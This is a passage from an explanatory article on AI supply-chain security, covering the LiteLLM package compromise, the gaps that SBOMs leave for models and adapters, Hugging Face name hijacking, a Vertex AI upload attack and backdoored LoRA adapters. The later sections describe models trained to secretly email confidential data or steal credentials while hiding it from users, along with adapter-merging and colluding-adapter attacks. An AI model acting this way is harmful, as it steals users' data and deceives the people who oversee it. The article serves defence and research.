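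LiteLLM and PyPI disagree on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, from the first upload at 10:39 UTC until PyPI quarantined them. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, including 1 hour and 19 minutes before anyone reported the problem. If PyPI counted from 10:39, the first report came at 11:58, after LiteLLM says the packages were quarantined. PyPI's figure is probably the better one, since PyPI carried out the quarantine and published its timeline later. LiteLLM told users to check any installation made between 10:39 and 16:00, by which time PyPI had deleted the packages.

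PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the two LiteLLM versions. It compared this with the package's normal traffic and estimated that 40–50% of installations took whatever version was newest.

### Which deployments a lockfile would have protected

A lockfile fixes exact versions, so it would have kept the malicious releases out of many deployments. LiteLLM reports that its official container image was safe because its requirements file also fixed the version of each dependency. But a lockfile works only if engineers made it before the attack and the installation uses it.

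| Deployment | Would a lockfile have protected it? |
|---|---|
| Application rebuilt during the attack from an older lockfile | Yes |
| Container that installs LiteLLM at startup | Only if the startup command installs from the lockfile |
| MCP server that a package runner starts | Not the application's lockfile, because the runner chooses packages separately |
| New project that installs a library which needs LiteLLM | Not the library's lockfile, because it doesn't apply to the library's users |
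| Application whose engineers updated its lockfile during the attack | No, because the new lockfile could record a malicious version as the correct one |

Many users were exposed through the dependencies of packages they installed. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* examined 2,337 packages that depend directly on LiteLLM and found that 2,054 of them (88%) allowed at least one of the malicious versions. Anyone who newly installed one of those 2,054 packages during the attack without their own lockfile could have received the malware.

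Pinning version numbers without hashes would have stopped this attack, because the attackers published new versions. It would not stop someone from adding a malicious file to an existing release. In July 2026, PyPI began rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to a PyPI blog post quoted by Willison (2026). For newer releases, the hashes in a lockfile still protect against an added file. PyPI notes that the common command `pip freeze` records versions but no hashes.

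PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore very recent releases. A three-day cooldown would have protected even a new project with no lockfile, because PyPI removed the malicious LiteLLM versions on the day they appeared. It would also delay security fixes by three days, so PyPI advises companies to scan for known vulnerabilities and let urgent updates through.

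## Why does a software bill of materials made at build time leave these parts out?

Most companies produce an SBOM with a generator, a program that searches files for evidence of software packages and lists the ones it recognises. The generator normally does this without running the software. It omits any part that leaves no recognisable evidence in those files.

### How a generator makes the list

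A generator run on a folder of source code looks for manifests and lockfiles by their usual names, such as `requirements.txt` for Python packages and `package-lock.json` for JavaScript ones. It copies the names and versions it finds into the SBOM. If a requirements file gives only a range of versions, the generator must either leave the version open or work out which one an installer would choose that day.

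A generator can also examine a finished container image. An image is made of layers, each containing the files that one build step added or changed. The generator combines the layers and looks for records that installers leave. Debian, a common version of Linux, keeps a text file that lists every installed system package. For each Python package, pip writes a metadata file with the package's name and version. These records show what the build installed, including packages that other packages needed, so they are usually better evidence than a requirements file.

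Software bill of materials generators rely on the standard records that installers keep, and models have no equivalent. Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Software Dependencies 2.0* that developers have not widely adopted any standard package manager for models. A downloaded model is a set of files in a folder, so a generator needs special rules to recognise it.

Suppose the engineers generate an SBOM from the document assistant's image on Monday. The table compares that SBOM with one running copy of the service on Thursday afternoon.

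| Part | SBOM of the image | Running service |
|---|---|---|
| Serving engine | vLLM, with its exact version | The same version |
| Python packages installed during the build | Name and version of each | The same versions, unless a later installation replaced one |
| Document-parsing package that the startup script installs | No entry | Version 2.4 |
| Base weights, tokenizer, configuration and chat template | No entry | In use since startup |
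| Python files stored beside the base model | No entry | Imported at startup, if the model needs them |
| Contracts and support adapters | No entry | Loaded at startup |
| Tax adapter | No entry | Loaded when someone asked a tax question |

Every entry in this SBOM is correct. The deployment specification names some of the missing parts, the base model and the two approved adapters, but a generator that examines only the image does not read it. For the tax adapter, even the specification gives only the repository from which vLLM may load adapters.

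Copying the base weights into the image would get them into the SBOM only if the generator recognised model files. Their inclusion might also depend on how the SBOM's author reads CISA's guidance, which allows an SBOM to exclude "non-code files". That category could include weights, but the guidance also counts AI systems among the components that an SBOM can list.

A missing entry can mislead people who rely on the list. According to CISA, SBOM recipients should be able to conclude that a newly reported vulnerability doesn't affect them if the vulnerable component isn't listed. Suppose a researcher reports a backdoor in the tax adapter. The company's security team searches its SBOMs, finds no match and closes the case, while the service keeps using the adapter.

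### Models that only the code names

Developers often choose a model with a line of code such as `AutoModel.from_pretrained("bert-base-uncased")`. A generator that reads the project's requirements file will list Transformers, the library that supplies this function. It won't list the model, because the model's name appears only as text inside the function call.

A more capable generator could search the code for such calls. It would find any name written directly into the code, but the name may instead come from a setting, a command or a user's request. The assistant's resolver gets the tax adapter's name from a request, so no search of vLLM's code would find it.

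Yasmin and colleagues did such a search. They started with a dataset of 28,575 GitHub repositories that load models from Hugging Face or PyTorch Hub. They randomly sampled 650 of those with at least 100 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow, and studied the 401 that used models for their main functions. Where the code didn't give a model's name directly, they traced it by hand through nearby code and configuration files.

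In 236 of the 401 projects (58.9%), only the source code named the models. Another 80 projects named some of their models elsewhere, and 85 (21.2%) named all of them elsewhere. Of those 85, 62 did so only in documentation written for people, such as a README file. The other 23, or 5.7% of the sample, named all their models in configuration files, but those files rarely specified which hub a model came from.

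Only 47 projects (12%) specified a model's version, and all of them did so in the code. So even a generator that found every model name would usually have no version to record.

Projects with several models had less complete records. Of the 193 projects with one model, 29.5% named it outside the code, while 13.5% of the 208 with several models named all of them outside the code. In 149 projects, some of the models were interchangeable, so a setting or a branch in the code could determine which one ran. For these projects, a list of every model named in the code would include some that a particular deployment never loads.

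These figures describe open-source projects as they stood in February 2024. The models they use date from 2012 to 2024, mostly from 2019 to 2022, so the study offers little evidence about newer ways of serving models and adapters. The projects also aren't production systems, and a company that runs one may name the model in a private deployment specification that the researchers wouldn't have seen. The results are good evidence that an SBOM generator would find few model declarations in a typical public repository, but they are weak evidence about companies' own records.

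Another study of open-source software, *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026), measured how often projects change their models. It compared successive releases, using 4,988 releases from 323 repositories. Developers added, removed or replaced a model in 406 of 2,814 transitions between releases (14.4%), about a third as often as they changed software libraries. Projects tended to accumulate models over time, and developers documented model changes less often than library changes.

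The method Banyongrakkul and colleagues used to find models also shows why SBOM generators can miss them. Studies of libraries usually compare declaration files such as `requirements.txt` from different releases. To find models, the researchers had to search the code for particular combinations of imported libraries and loading functions.

The study's figure of 14.4% of releases with a model change is probably too low for a service like the document assistant. The study compared only the code in each release, so it could not detect an adapter that a running service fetched between releases, or new weights that a model's owner published under an old name. A new SBOM for every release could miss these changes too.

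### What an entry for an adapter can contain

SPDX and CycloneDX, the two most widely used SBOM formats, can both describe models, so a company that knew about the tax adapter could list it in either.

SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, groups its fields into profiles by purpose. According to SPDX, the AI profile covers a model's architecture, training, performance and dependencies, and a separate profile covers datasets. Version 3.0 can also record relationships, such as one model's descent from another.

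*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) checked these profiles against six uses, including legal compliance and responding to security incidents. Feedback from two small working groups was mostly positive. This suggests that the fields are useful, but doesn't show whether a completed list matches a running service.

In January, SPDX (2026) announced the first release candidate of version 3.1 for testing and warned that features could still change. Its news page listed no final release by early September. The candidate revises the AI profile and adds profiles for services and operations. In the talk *What's new in SPDX 3.1*, Bennet (2026), who co-chairs the group that maintains the AI and dataset profiles, presented the service profile as a response to cloud systems for which traditional package-based SBOMs are "insufficient".

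CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) made version 1.7 a formal standard, which covers machine learning models. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* (March 2026) shows how to describe a model as a component and record the model it came from under `pedigree`. The guide lists adapters among the changes to record there.

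An entry for the tax adapter could look like this, with words in capitals in place of real identifiers:

```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "example-tax/adapters/tax",
  "version": "ADAPTER-COMMIT",
  "purl": "pkg:huggingface/example-tax/adapters@ADAPTER-COMMIT#tax",
  "hashes": [
    { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "DIGEST-OF-WEIGHTS-FILE" }
  ],
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [
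      {
        "type": "machine-learning-model",
        "name": "example-base/model-7b",
        "purl": "pkg:huggingface/example-base/model-7b@BASE-COMMIT"
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

The `purl` field contains a package URL, a standard identifier that gives the hub, repository, commit and folder. The hash identifies the weights file. The ancestor is the base model for which the contractor trained the adapter.

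The hash above doesn't cover the adapter's configuration file, which can change the strength of the correction. CycloneDX can list each file in a repository as a separate component, so the configuration file could have its own entry and hash. The SBOM should also record which base model the service actually applies the adapter to, since it may not be the one in the pedigree. CycloneDX has a separate section for dependencies that can hold this.

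The entry for the ancestor also needs to record a commit. In the guide's example of a fine-tuned model, the base model's identifier has no version, so a reader can tell which repository the base model came from but not which weights were used.

### What the formats still lack

Nathanson, Lee and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory looked for gaps in both formats while developing AIRS, a framework for checking the security of language models. Their paper *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) describes how the project began with a long AIBOM form, which they tried on Meta's Llama 3.3 models in the laboratory's internal AI service. Many of the form's questions required information that was unpublished or impossible to verify.

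The researchers therefore designed AIRS around evidence that a program could collect. Its 41 fields include file hashes, records of blocked loads and the results of backdoor tests. In a demonstration with one 20-billion-parameter model, the loader accepted an intact weights file and rejected two others, one in an unsafe format and one in which the researchers had changed a single byte.

Four of the AIRS fields are especially relevant to adapters:

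- the declared base model
- the declared adapters and where they attach to it
- a list of the adapters actually attached
- a checksum or signature for each adapter

The researchers compared 26 of the 41 fields with SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6 as of October 2025. They found no clear counterpart in either format for the declared adapters or the list of attached ones, and found one for the base model only in SPDX. They did not include the adapter checksums in the comparison.

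The finding about base models in CycloneDX was too strict, because version 1.6 already had the pedigree section, and the 2026 guide now explains how to use it to record them. An ordinary hash field can also hold an adapter's checksum, as the entry above shows.

CycloneDX 1.7 can list an adapter as a model, but it has no dedicated fields for the adapter's rank, its scaling or the matrices it changes. A company can store these as free-form properties, but another company's software may not recognize the names it chooses. An entry for an adapter also doesn't show by itself that a service has loaded it. To determine that, a reader would need to know how and when someone made the list.

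### Can a list describe a service that keeps changing?

Some people argue that a static list is the wrong tool for a system that changes while it runs. VentureBeat contrasts software dependencies, which are chosen at build time, with model dependencies, which are chosen later, and this difference supports the argument. The argument is strongest for reinforcement learning, because if a trainer replaces an adapter every minute, a list of exact versions goes out of date just as fast.

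Many of the people who make this argument sell runtime monitoring tools, so they have a commercial reason to emphasise the limits of SBOMs. Nathanson and colleagues, who work at a university laboratory, also concluded that a bill of materials is insufficient, but their main objection was that even a perfectly current list of parts doesn't show how those parts could combine to create a vulnerability.

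Others reply that SBOMs aren't limited to build time. Ecma International lists an operations bill of materials among the kinds that CycloneDX supports. CISA's 2023 list of six SBOM types includes one that explicitly covers parts that software loads while running. On this view, engineers are at fault for letting services load parts that nobody has declared.

| SBOM type | What its author examines | Would it list the tax adapter? |
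|---|---|---|
| Design | Plans for the software | Only if the plans name it |
| Source | Source code and declared dependencies | No |
| Build | Information from the build process | No |
| Analyzed | A finished product, such as a container image | No |
| Deployed | Software present on a system | Only if its files have already arrived and the generator recognises them |
| Runtime | The running software, including parts it loads dynamically | Yes, if it is loaded at the time and the generator can detect adapters |

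For the document assistant, the second view is largely right. Its engineers could name the tax adapter and its commit in the deployment specification and block every other adapter. A list made at deploy time would then accurately show which adapters the service could use, even though the adapter file would arrive later. The company would need a new list only when it approved a new adapter or version.

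That solution doesn't work for a service that lets users request any compatible adapter on Hugging Face, because the operator can't list them all in advance. An investigator also can't use a list of permitted adapters to find out which one produced a bad answer at 11:20. For that, the company needs a runtime inventory, a record of what the service actually loaded.

That record can be called an SBOM, but it is still hard to produce. A generator that examines a running container could find the document-parsing package through pip's records. It would miss the tax adapter unless it could also query vLLM or interpret vLLM's files. A list made at noon would also omit an adapter that the service loaded at 12:05 and removed at 12:30.

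Both sides accept that some services need a record made at runtime, so they disagree less about practice than they seem to. Restricting what a service may load is still worthwhile, because it makes the advance list more useful and leaves less to record at runtime.

### What official texts ask companies to list

CISA's 2026 guidance on minimum elements doesn't directly address an adapter that a service fetches after release. Under the guidance, an SBOM should list all the components that make up the software, which seems to include the tax adapter once the service has loaded it. But the guidance ties new SBOMs to new versions, updates, builds and releases. The tax adapter arrives without a new build or release, and the guidance doesn't specify whether loading it counts as an update.

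An SBOM can also be ambiguous about when it was made. "After build" could mean a scan of the finished image or an inventory of the running service. CISA allows more specific terms, so an author should use one.

CISA acknowledges that frequent changes to cloud software could overwhelm both the companies that send SBOMs and those that receive them. It suggests that this may matter less because operators usually specify precisely what software goes into a container. The document assistant is a counterexample, since its container is precisely specified but its adapters arrive separately. A better fit for the assistant is CISA's other suggestion that companies could provide snapshots through an API, an interface that other programs can query.

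CISA asks SBOM authors to state when they don't know, or are withholding, information for a required field. That helps with a listed model whose hash is missing, but not with an adapter that has no entry at all. CycloneDX partly addresses this by letting an author mark a list of components as complete, incomplete or of unknown completeness. An accurate SBOM for the assistant's deployment would be marked incomplete as long as the service could load unlisted adapters.

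The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies began their separate guidance for AI in June 2025 by publishing a shared vision of what an SBOM for AI should achieve, with an illustrative list of the broad groups of information it should contain. The following May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) filled in the details with seven groups of elements, which cover the SBOM itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance.

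The elements for models would hold much of what the tax adapter's entry needs, including a name, version, producer and hash. A model's description can also include the earlier model it was fine-tuned from. There is no separate element for adapters, so an author would have to list the tax adapter as a model or as another system component.

It is less clear whether the SBOM's author must list a newly loaded adapter at all. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group describes an SBOM for AI as an inventory of components "used in building an AI system", which suggests a list completed before the service starts. But the group also asks for the components in the system and the date of the system's latest update, and it counts model updates, so the adapter could well belong on the list. The guidance doesn't specify how soon the author would have to add it.

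Another element covers data flows, including the interfaces of external services the system uses. An author could use it to disclose that the assistant fetches adapters from Hugging Face. This would warn readers that the list of models might change, even if it didn't identify the files.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is binding law, unlike the voluntary G7 guidance. CISA notes that the act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. Under the text adopted in 2024, manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents from September 11, 2026. Most other duties, including the SBOM requirement, apply from December 11, 2027.

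The act requires the SBOM to cover at least a product's top-level dependencies, and defines it as a record of components "included in" the product's software. An adapter that ships with the product fits that definition, but it is less clear whether one that the product downloads later does. A manufacturer could argue that the product includes only the code that fetches the adapter. A regulator could reply that the manufacturer designed the product to use the adapter, and that the duty to handle vulnerabilities continues after the sale.

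The act probably doesn't cover the document assistant, because the company built it for its own employees and doesn't sell it. If the company packaged the assistant as a product for other businesses in the EU, it would have to decide whether to list the tax adapter, and listing it would be safer.

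## Does a model's name always fetch the same files?

A deployment specification may identify the document assistant's base model only as `example-base/model-7b`. That name refers to a Hugging Face repository, and the repository's owner can change its files. The name can also pass to a different owner.

### From a name to files

The first half of the name is the account that published the model, and the second half is one of that account's repositories. Hugging Face keeps each model in Git, a version-control system for source code. Git saves every version as a commit and identifies it by a 40-character hash. A branch is a name that moves to each new commit added to it. A tag is a name the owner attaches to one commit, usually to mark a release, though the owner can move it later.

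A program that requests a file can specify a branch, tag or commit as the revision. If it doesn't, it gets the latest version on the `main` branch, according to Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub*. This default appears in download addresses, such as one containing `/resolve/main/` in Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation*.

| Revision requested | What the program gets | When the files can change |
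|---|---|---|
| None | The latest commit on `main` | Whenever the owner updates the repository |
| A tag, such as `v1.0` | The commit that the tag points to | When the owner moves the tag |
| A full commit hash | That commit, or an error if the repository no longer has it | Never |

Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* explains that the download software saves the current commit hash in a small file named after the branch or tag, and updates that file on later downloads. Transformers tries to find the commit early and use it for the rest of the loading process, according to a forum answer in *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained*. A log that records only the requested revision would therefore show `main`, even though the software had already resolved that name to an exact commit.

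Few of the open-source projects that Yasmin and colleagues studied specified a model's version, so most projects probably load whatever is on the default branch at the time.

A model name in another firm's API may not always refer to the same model. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) lists the lack of version pinning as a coding fault and contrasts `gpt-4o`, which the provider could point to a newer model, with the dated snapshot `gpt-4o-2024-11-20`. The weights, prompts and safety filters behind the undated name could all change without notice. The dated name is safer, but customers still have to trust the provider to keep it fixed, because they can't compute the digest of a model on someone else's machines.

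### When a name gets a new owner

When someone deletes a Hugging Face account, anyone can register its name. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of Palo Alto Networks' security research group Unit 42, showed how an attacker could exploit this by registering the abandoned name and creating a repository with the same name as the old model. Programs that request the model by name then download the attacker's files.

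Suppose the contractor who made the assistant's tax adapter closes the `example-tax` account. New requests to Hugging Face for the adapter fail with a "not found" error until someone else registers the name. Those failures might alert the company's engineers. But if the assistant keeps the adapter in memory during that time, nobody will see an error, and the next restart could load the new owner's adapter. The resolver's list of permitted repositories wouldn't prevent this, because the name is still on it.

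A transfer is harder to notice. If a larger firm buys the contractor and moves the adapter to its own account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one. The assistant keeps working, so its engineers have no reason to update the name. If the contractor then deletes the old account, an attacker could register the account name and recreate the repository. The redirect would stop, and the assistant would load the attacker's files without an outage.

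Hugging Face seems to intend new repositories to take precedence over redirects. In the thread *How to prevent automatic redirection of repo url?* on its forum, patrickramos asked why an old name still redirected after a new repository had taken it. The reply attributed this to the browser's cache and mentioned a change that should fix it.

GitHub's redirects also stop working when an owner reuses a repository's old name. According to GitHub's *Renaming a repository*, GitHub doesn't redirect calls to a renamed action (a reusable program that runs in other people's build systems) at all, so workflows that use it fail. This is inconvenient, but it means someone has to look at the new name before the code runs again.

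### The demonstrations on Vertex AI and Azure

Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry are cloud services for building and running AI applications. Both let customers deploy Hugging Face models from a catalogue. Saraf and Balassiano found that each catalogue included models whose authors had deleted their Hugging Face accounts. For each service, they registered the name of one deleted account and uploaded a model with code that would give them remote access.

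Both attacks worked when the researchers deployed the models. On Vertex AI, they got into a container with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. On Azure, they gained the permissions of the endpoint that served the model, which could have been a starting point for an attack on the customer's other systems. The researchers later removed the harmful code from the repositories.

Google had put a green check mark on the models it offered for deployment to show it had verified that they could run on Vertex AI. That verification did not cover who controlled a model's name on the day a customer deployed it.

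Saraf and Balassiano also searched GitHub for code that loads Hugging Face models, then checked whether the model authors' names were available. They found "thousands of susceptible repositories", including some popular ones, but gave no exact count. This finding measures exposure, meaning projects that an attacker could target. Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data science, also offered several models whose names an attacker could take over, so people could be at risk without using Hugging Face directly.

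Google received the report in February 2025 and now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks those models from being deployed. If the scan checks only whether an account exists, it could miss a name that someone re-registers between two scans. Saraf and Balassiano also notified Microsoft and Hugging Face. Neither their report nor SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* mentions a change by either company, and the researchers wrote that the risk still existed.

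*Your Space is My Zone* (2026) found a similar problem with Spaces, applications hosted on Hugging Face. After someone deletes a Space, another user can take over its web address, and websites that embedded the old application will load the new one. In *How to change your username*, a forum thread from July 2026, a contributor looked for Hugging Face's rules on renaming organisations and found no public documentation on whether the old name continues to redirect, or for how long. A company should assume that someone else can still take over an abandoned name.

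### A file that changes between upload and use

A company can also choose the right file and end up deploying a different one. *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026), another Unit 42 report, describes a flaw in Google's Python library for Vertex AI. When a customer uploaded a model, the library first copied it to a storage bucket. Unless the customer specified a bucket, the library derived the bucket's name from the customer's project ID and region. Bucket names are unique across Google's cloud, so an attacker who predicted the name could create the bucket first. The library checked that the bucket existed but not that the customer owned it.

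The customer's model then went into the attacker's bucket. The attacker had about 2.5 seconds to replace it before Google's service read the file, and in Hadad's test an automated replacement took 1.4 seconds. The model was in a Python format called pickle, which can run code when a program opens the file. Once the customer deployed the model, the attacker's code ran and sent out credentials. Hadad could use them to read model files from other deployments in the same Google-managed project and list the names of the customer's data tables. The attack worked only if the customer's default bucket for that region did not already exist.

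Google has fixed the flaw. Version 1.144.0 of the library, released on March 31, 2026, added a random string to the bucket's name, and version 1.148.0, released on April 15, added an ownership check. Hadad had tested versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0. Customers run the library on their own machines, so they have both fixes only if they have upgraded to version 1.148.0 or later.

Pinning the model to a commit on Hugging Face would not have stopped this attack, because the file was replaced after the download. The company could have detected the replacement by comparing the file's digest from before the upload with its digest just before loading. In Hadad's test, the file grew from 601 to 2,945 bytes, so even a size check would have detected the change.

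### What a pinned base model leaves open

Commit pinning works well against a hijacked name. If the new owner's repository lacks the pinned commit, the download fails. If the new owner has uploaded a copy of the old repository with its history, the download returns the original files.

However, each pin applies to one request, and loading a model may involve several. Suppose the company's engineers write a short program to test a new base model with the tax adapter:

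```python
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    "example-base/model-7b",
    revision="BASE-COMMIT",
    trust_remote_code=True,
)
tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained("example-base/model-7b")
model = PeftModel.from_pretrained(
    model, "example-tax/adapters", subfolder="tax"
)
```

`BASE-COMMIT` stands for a full commit hash. The base model's configuration file says that its Python code is in another repository, `example-lab/shared-code`.

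| Part | What the program fixes | Substitution that still succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights and configuration | The exact commit | None, as long as the hub returns the right files |
| Python code for the base model | The name of the second repository | Its owner can publish new code, which runs on the company's machine |
| Tokenizer and chat template | The name of the base repository | Its owner can change how the program cuts up text, or add an instruction to every prompt |
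| Tax adapter | The repository and folder | The contractor, or a new owner of the name, can publish different weights |

The unpinned code is the most dangerous of these. The configuration file is fixed, but it points to a branch whose contents can change. The two-repository flaw in vLLM involved the same kind of pointer.

The engineers can close these gaps by adding a `revision` to the requests for the tokenizer and the adapter. Transformers has a separate setting, `code_revision`, for code in another repository. vLLM's Hugging Face resolver downloads an adapter's current version. For the running service, it would therefore be better to download the tax adapter at a chosen commit beforehand and load it from an absolute local path.

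### Digests, mirrors and packages

According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, downloading a repository and uploading it to another account doesn't preserve its Git history. The copy gets a new commit hash even if every file is identical. The files' SHA-256 digests stay the same, so engineers can use them to check that a copy matches the original. A digest check also catches a damaged or altered download, whereas pinning a commit by itself only requests a particular version.

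Saraf and Balassiano recommend that companies with sensitive or production systems scan and check models, then copy them into storage they control. The service then no longer depends on who owns a name on the public hub. JFrog's *Hugging Face Repositories* shows how to point Hugging Face's software to a private registry by setting the variable `HF_ENDPOINT`. Engineers can keep the same model names in their code. But a container without the variable would still contact the public hub, so the company should also block that connection.

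A mirror also needs a rule about which models it accepts, because one that automatically fetches any model it doesn't have can pass on a hijacked one, as the cloud catalogues did.

A company can also package models to store them in the same registry as its container images. ModelPack (2025), a specification from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), defines such a package. It builds on the standard format for container images and treats model files as opaque data, so a valid package can still contain a harmful model.

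*Cloud-Native AI Model Management and Distribution for Inference Workloads* (Qi, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) describes a model package whose manifest lists each file's size and SHA-256 digest, and labels weights, configuration, code and documentation separately. The manifest has its own digest, which changes if any file changes, so one digest in a deployment specification can fix the contents of the whole package. Kubernetes can attach the package to a container as a read-only folder.

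The example also shows how a company could lose this protection. Its deployment specification refers to the package by a tag, `v1`, and has each machine download the package only if it has no saved copy. If someone moved the tag, machines with a copy would keep serving the old model while new ones served the replacement. Harbor, the registry in the example, can make tags immutable, but a digest identifies the same files regardless of that setting. The example's packing list also omits the tokenizer files, so engineers who copied the list would have to add them or fetch them elsewhere.

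Companies are more likely to use a packaging format if their existing tools support it. Docker's tool for running models originally had its own format and can now also produce ModelPack packages, according to CNCF's *Advancing AI model interoperability with Docker and ModelPack* (2026).

### What pinning costs

The pinned assistant no longer receives fixes automatically. If the contractor corrects an outdated tax rule in the adapter, the assistant will keep giving the old answer. If the developers of the base model repair a security flaw in its Python code, the company will keep running the flawed version until someone changes the pin.

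*LLM Code Smells* recommends updating versions through change control, which means reviewing and recording each change. For the assistant, a scheduled job could check for new commits and notify an engineer, who would read any changed code and test the new version before updating the pin. The engineer would also have to test the parts together, because the contractor trained the tax adapter for one version of the base model and it may work badly with another.

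A pin also doesn't keep the files available. If the contractor deletes the repository, a server without a saved copy can't load the adapter, so a company that pins a public model should keep its own copy.

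## Can scanning find a harmful adapter before it is loaded?

Pinning ensures that the document assistant loads the same tax adapter that the company's engineers examined, but they may have missed something. The main worry is a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that stays hidden until a particular word, phrase or topic (the trigger) appears.

Scanning can miss a harmful adapter if the scanner never receives the file, if it searches for executable code in a file that contains only numbers, or if the adapter does harm only in combination with another. Even a scan that avoids these problems may fail if nobody guesses the input that triggers the harmful behavior.

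The assistant's resolver downloads and loads the tax adapter while handling a single request, so a scanner that checks only the company's registry never receives the file. A scan can also come too early. In Hadad's attack on Vertex AI, the attacker replaced the model after the customer uploaded it, so scanning the customer's own copy would have found nothing. A scan result applies only to the exact file scanned, so engineers should record that file's digest with the result.

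### Scanning for code

Many older model files use pickle, the format that let Hadad's code run when a program opened the file. Pickle saves a Python object as instructions for rebuilding it, and those instructions can call almost any Python function, including ones that run system commands. Tools such as PickleScan read the instructions without running them and report calls to functions they classify as dangerous. An attacker can get past such a tool by using a dangerous function the tool doesn't flag, or by building a file that Python and the scanner interpret differently.

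Safetensors, a newer format from Hugging Face, avoids this problem because its files contain no instructions for the loader to run. Each file has a header that gives the name, shape and number type of every table of weights, followed by the weights.

A code scanner will find nothing in a safetensors adapter even if it has a backdoor, because a backdoor in the weights contains no code. Red Hat complains that people scan programs for viruses but not safetensors files. An ordinary virus scan would add little, though, because it looks for known malicious code. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists unsafe model files, compromised adapters and manipulated tokenizers as separate weaknesses. Requiring safetensors fixes only the unsafe files.

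### An adapter that forwarded confidential data

In *The Mole in the Model*, Kaplan (2026) demonstrated a backdoored adapter on behalf of Origin, a company developing software to monitor AI agents. The adapter modified a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, in the role of an assistant in a drug company's laboratory. When a researcher's message contained confidential drug data, the model used an email tool to try to send the data to an outside address, then answered the researcher without mentioning the email. The tool was a dummy that sent nothing.

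Red Hat reproduced the attack on vLLM in September 2026. Its adapter was a 35-megabyte safetensors file trained on 270 examples, 130 of them poisoned and the rest showing normal behaviour. Kaplan puts the number at about 200, half of them poisoned.

Red Hat reports results for four prompts, and without the adapter the model behaved normally on all of them. With the adapter, it forwarded the data on both prompts that contained confidential material and behaved normally on the two controls, one of which asked it to email a colleague. The trigger was a topic, so searching for a suspicious phrase would not have found it.

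The test shows that such an adapter is possible, but four prompts are weak evidence of how reliably it works. An adapter that forwarded data on only half of all confidential prompts would do so on both test prompts a quarter of the time, and one that misbehaved on half of all ordinary prompts would pass both controls just as often. Kaplan calls the model "deliberately weak" and warns that results may vary.

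The visible answer was also less convincing than Red Hat suggests. When the researcher asked for help writing a section on a compound's stability, the base model offered a template, while the backdoored one gave three vague bullet points. An attentive user might have noticed the poor answer, but only a record of the model's tool calls would have shown the email. A tester who reads only the answers could therefore approve this adapter.

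Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Sleeper Cell*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to steal credentials through its command-line tool, but only when the date in its instructions was in 2026. They then gave it software tasks with earlier dates, at 21 settings of how randomly it chose its words. The model still misbehaved in an average of 0.7% of cases. At that rate, a tester who didn't know the trigger would have about an even chance of catching the model by running 100 ordinary tasks and recording every tool call.

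The model scored 88% on the researchers' own test of tool use, compared with 45% for the original model, which would make it attractive to download. It scored within a few points of the original on several standard benchmarks, but its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell from 0.81 to 0.57. Harmless fine-tuning can also lower scores, so such a drop is a reason to investigate an adapter but doesn't prove that it has a backdoor.

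### A backdoor merged into useful adapters

An attacker can hide a backdoor in a useful adapter without having trained that adapter. In *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained an adapter that only made a model mention Amazon when someone asked about OpenAI. They then merged it with a mathematics adapter for Llama-2-7B without further training.

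| Model | Score on MathQA, a mathematics test | Answers with the inserted name |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B alone | 0.277 | Not reported |
| With the clean mathematics adapter | 0.302 | 0% |
| With the merged adapter | 0.299 | 90% |

A user who judged the merged adapter by its performance on mathematics would have had no reason to reject it. The backdoor also survived when the researchers combined an infected mathematics adapter with a clean programming adapter. The model still inserted the name in 80% of answers.

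*LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, used newer models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and covered ten tasks, including medical questions and programming. The researchers found that an attacker could train one backdoor adapter and merge it with many useful ones, and that the merged adapters largely kept both the backdoor and the useful ability.

Each merged adapter is a new file with a new digest, so blocking the digests of known harmful adapters would not stop it. But the whole backdoor is in that one file, so a tester who happened to use the trigger could find it without loading any other adapter.

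The 2024 experiments also suggested a partial defence. The researchers removed an infected adapter's corrections to the feed-forward layers, the parts of a language model that process each token separately. The rate of inserted names fell from 92.5% to 35%, and the MathQA score didn't drop. However, an attacker may be able to adapt, as the 2025 paper includes a variant of the attack designed to evade a potentially effective defence.

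Testing an adapter on one base model doesn't establish how it will behave on another. Liu and colleagues' infected mathematics adapter, trained for Llama-2, still inserted the name in 60% of answers when they applied it to the chat version of that model. An infected programming adapter did so in only 15%.

### Adapters that do harm only together

In an attack called Colluding LoRA, each adapter seems safe by itself. Promptfoo's *Colluding LoRA Emergent Harm*, an entry in a vulnerability catalogue, summarises research that used Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 2B. In its example, one adapter changes writing style and the other helps with mathematics. With either adapter alone, the model does that adapter's task and refuses harmful requests. When a user merges the two, the model needs no trigger phrase to comply with direct requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, two standard collections of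 harmful prompts.

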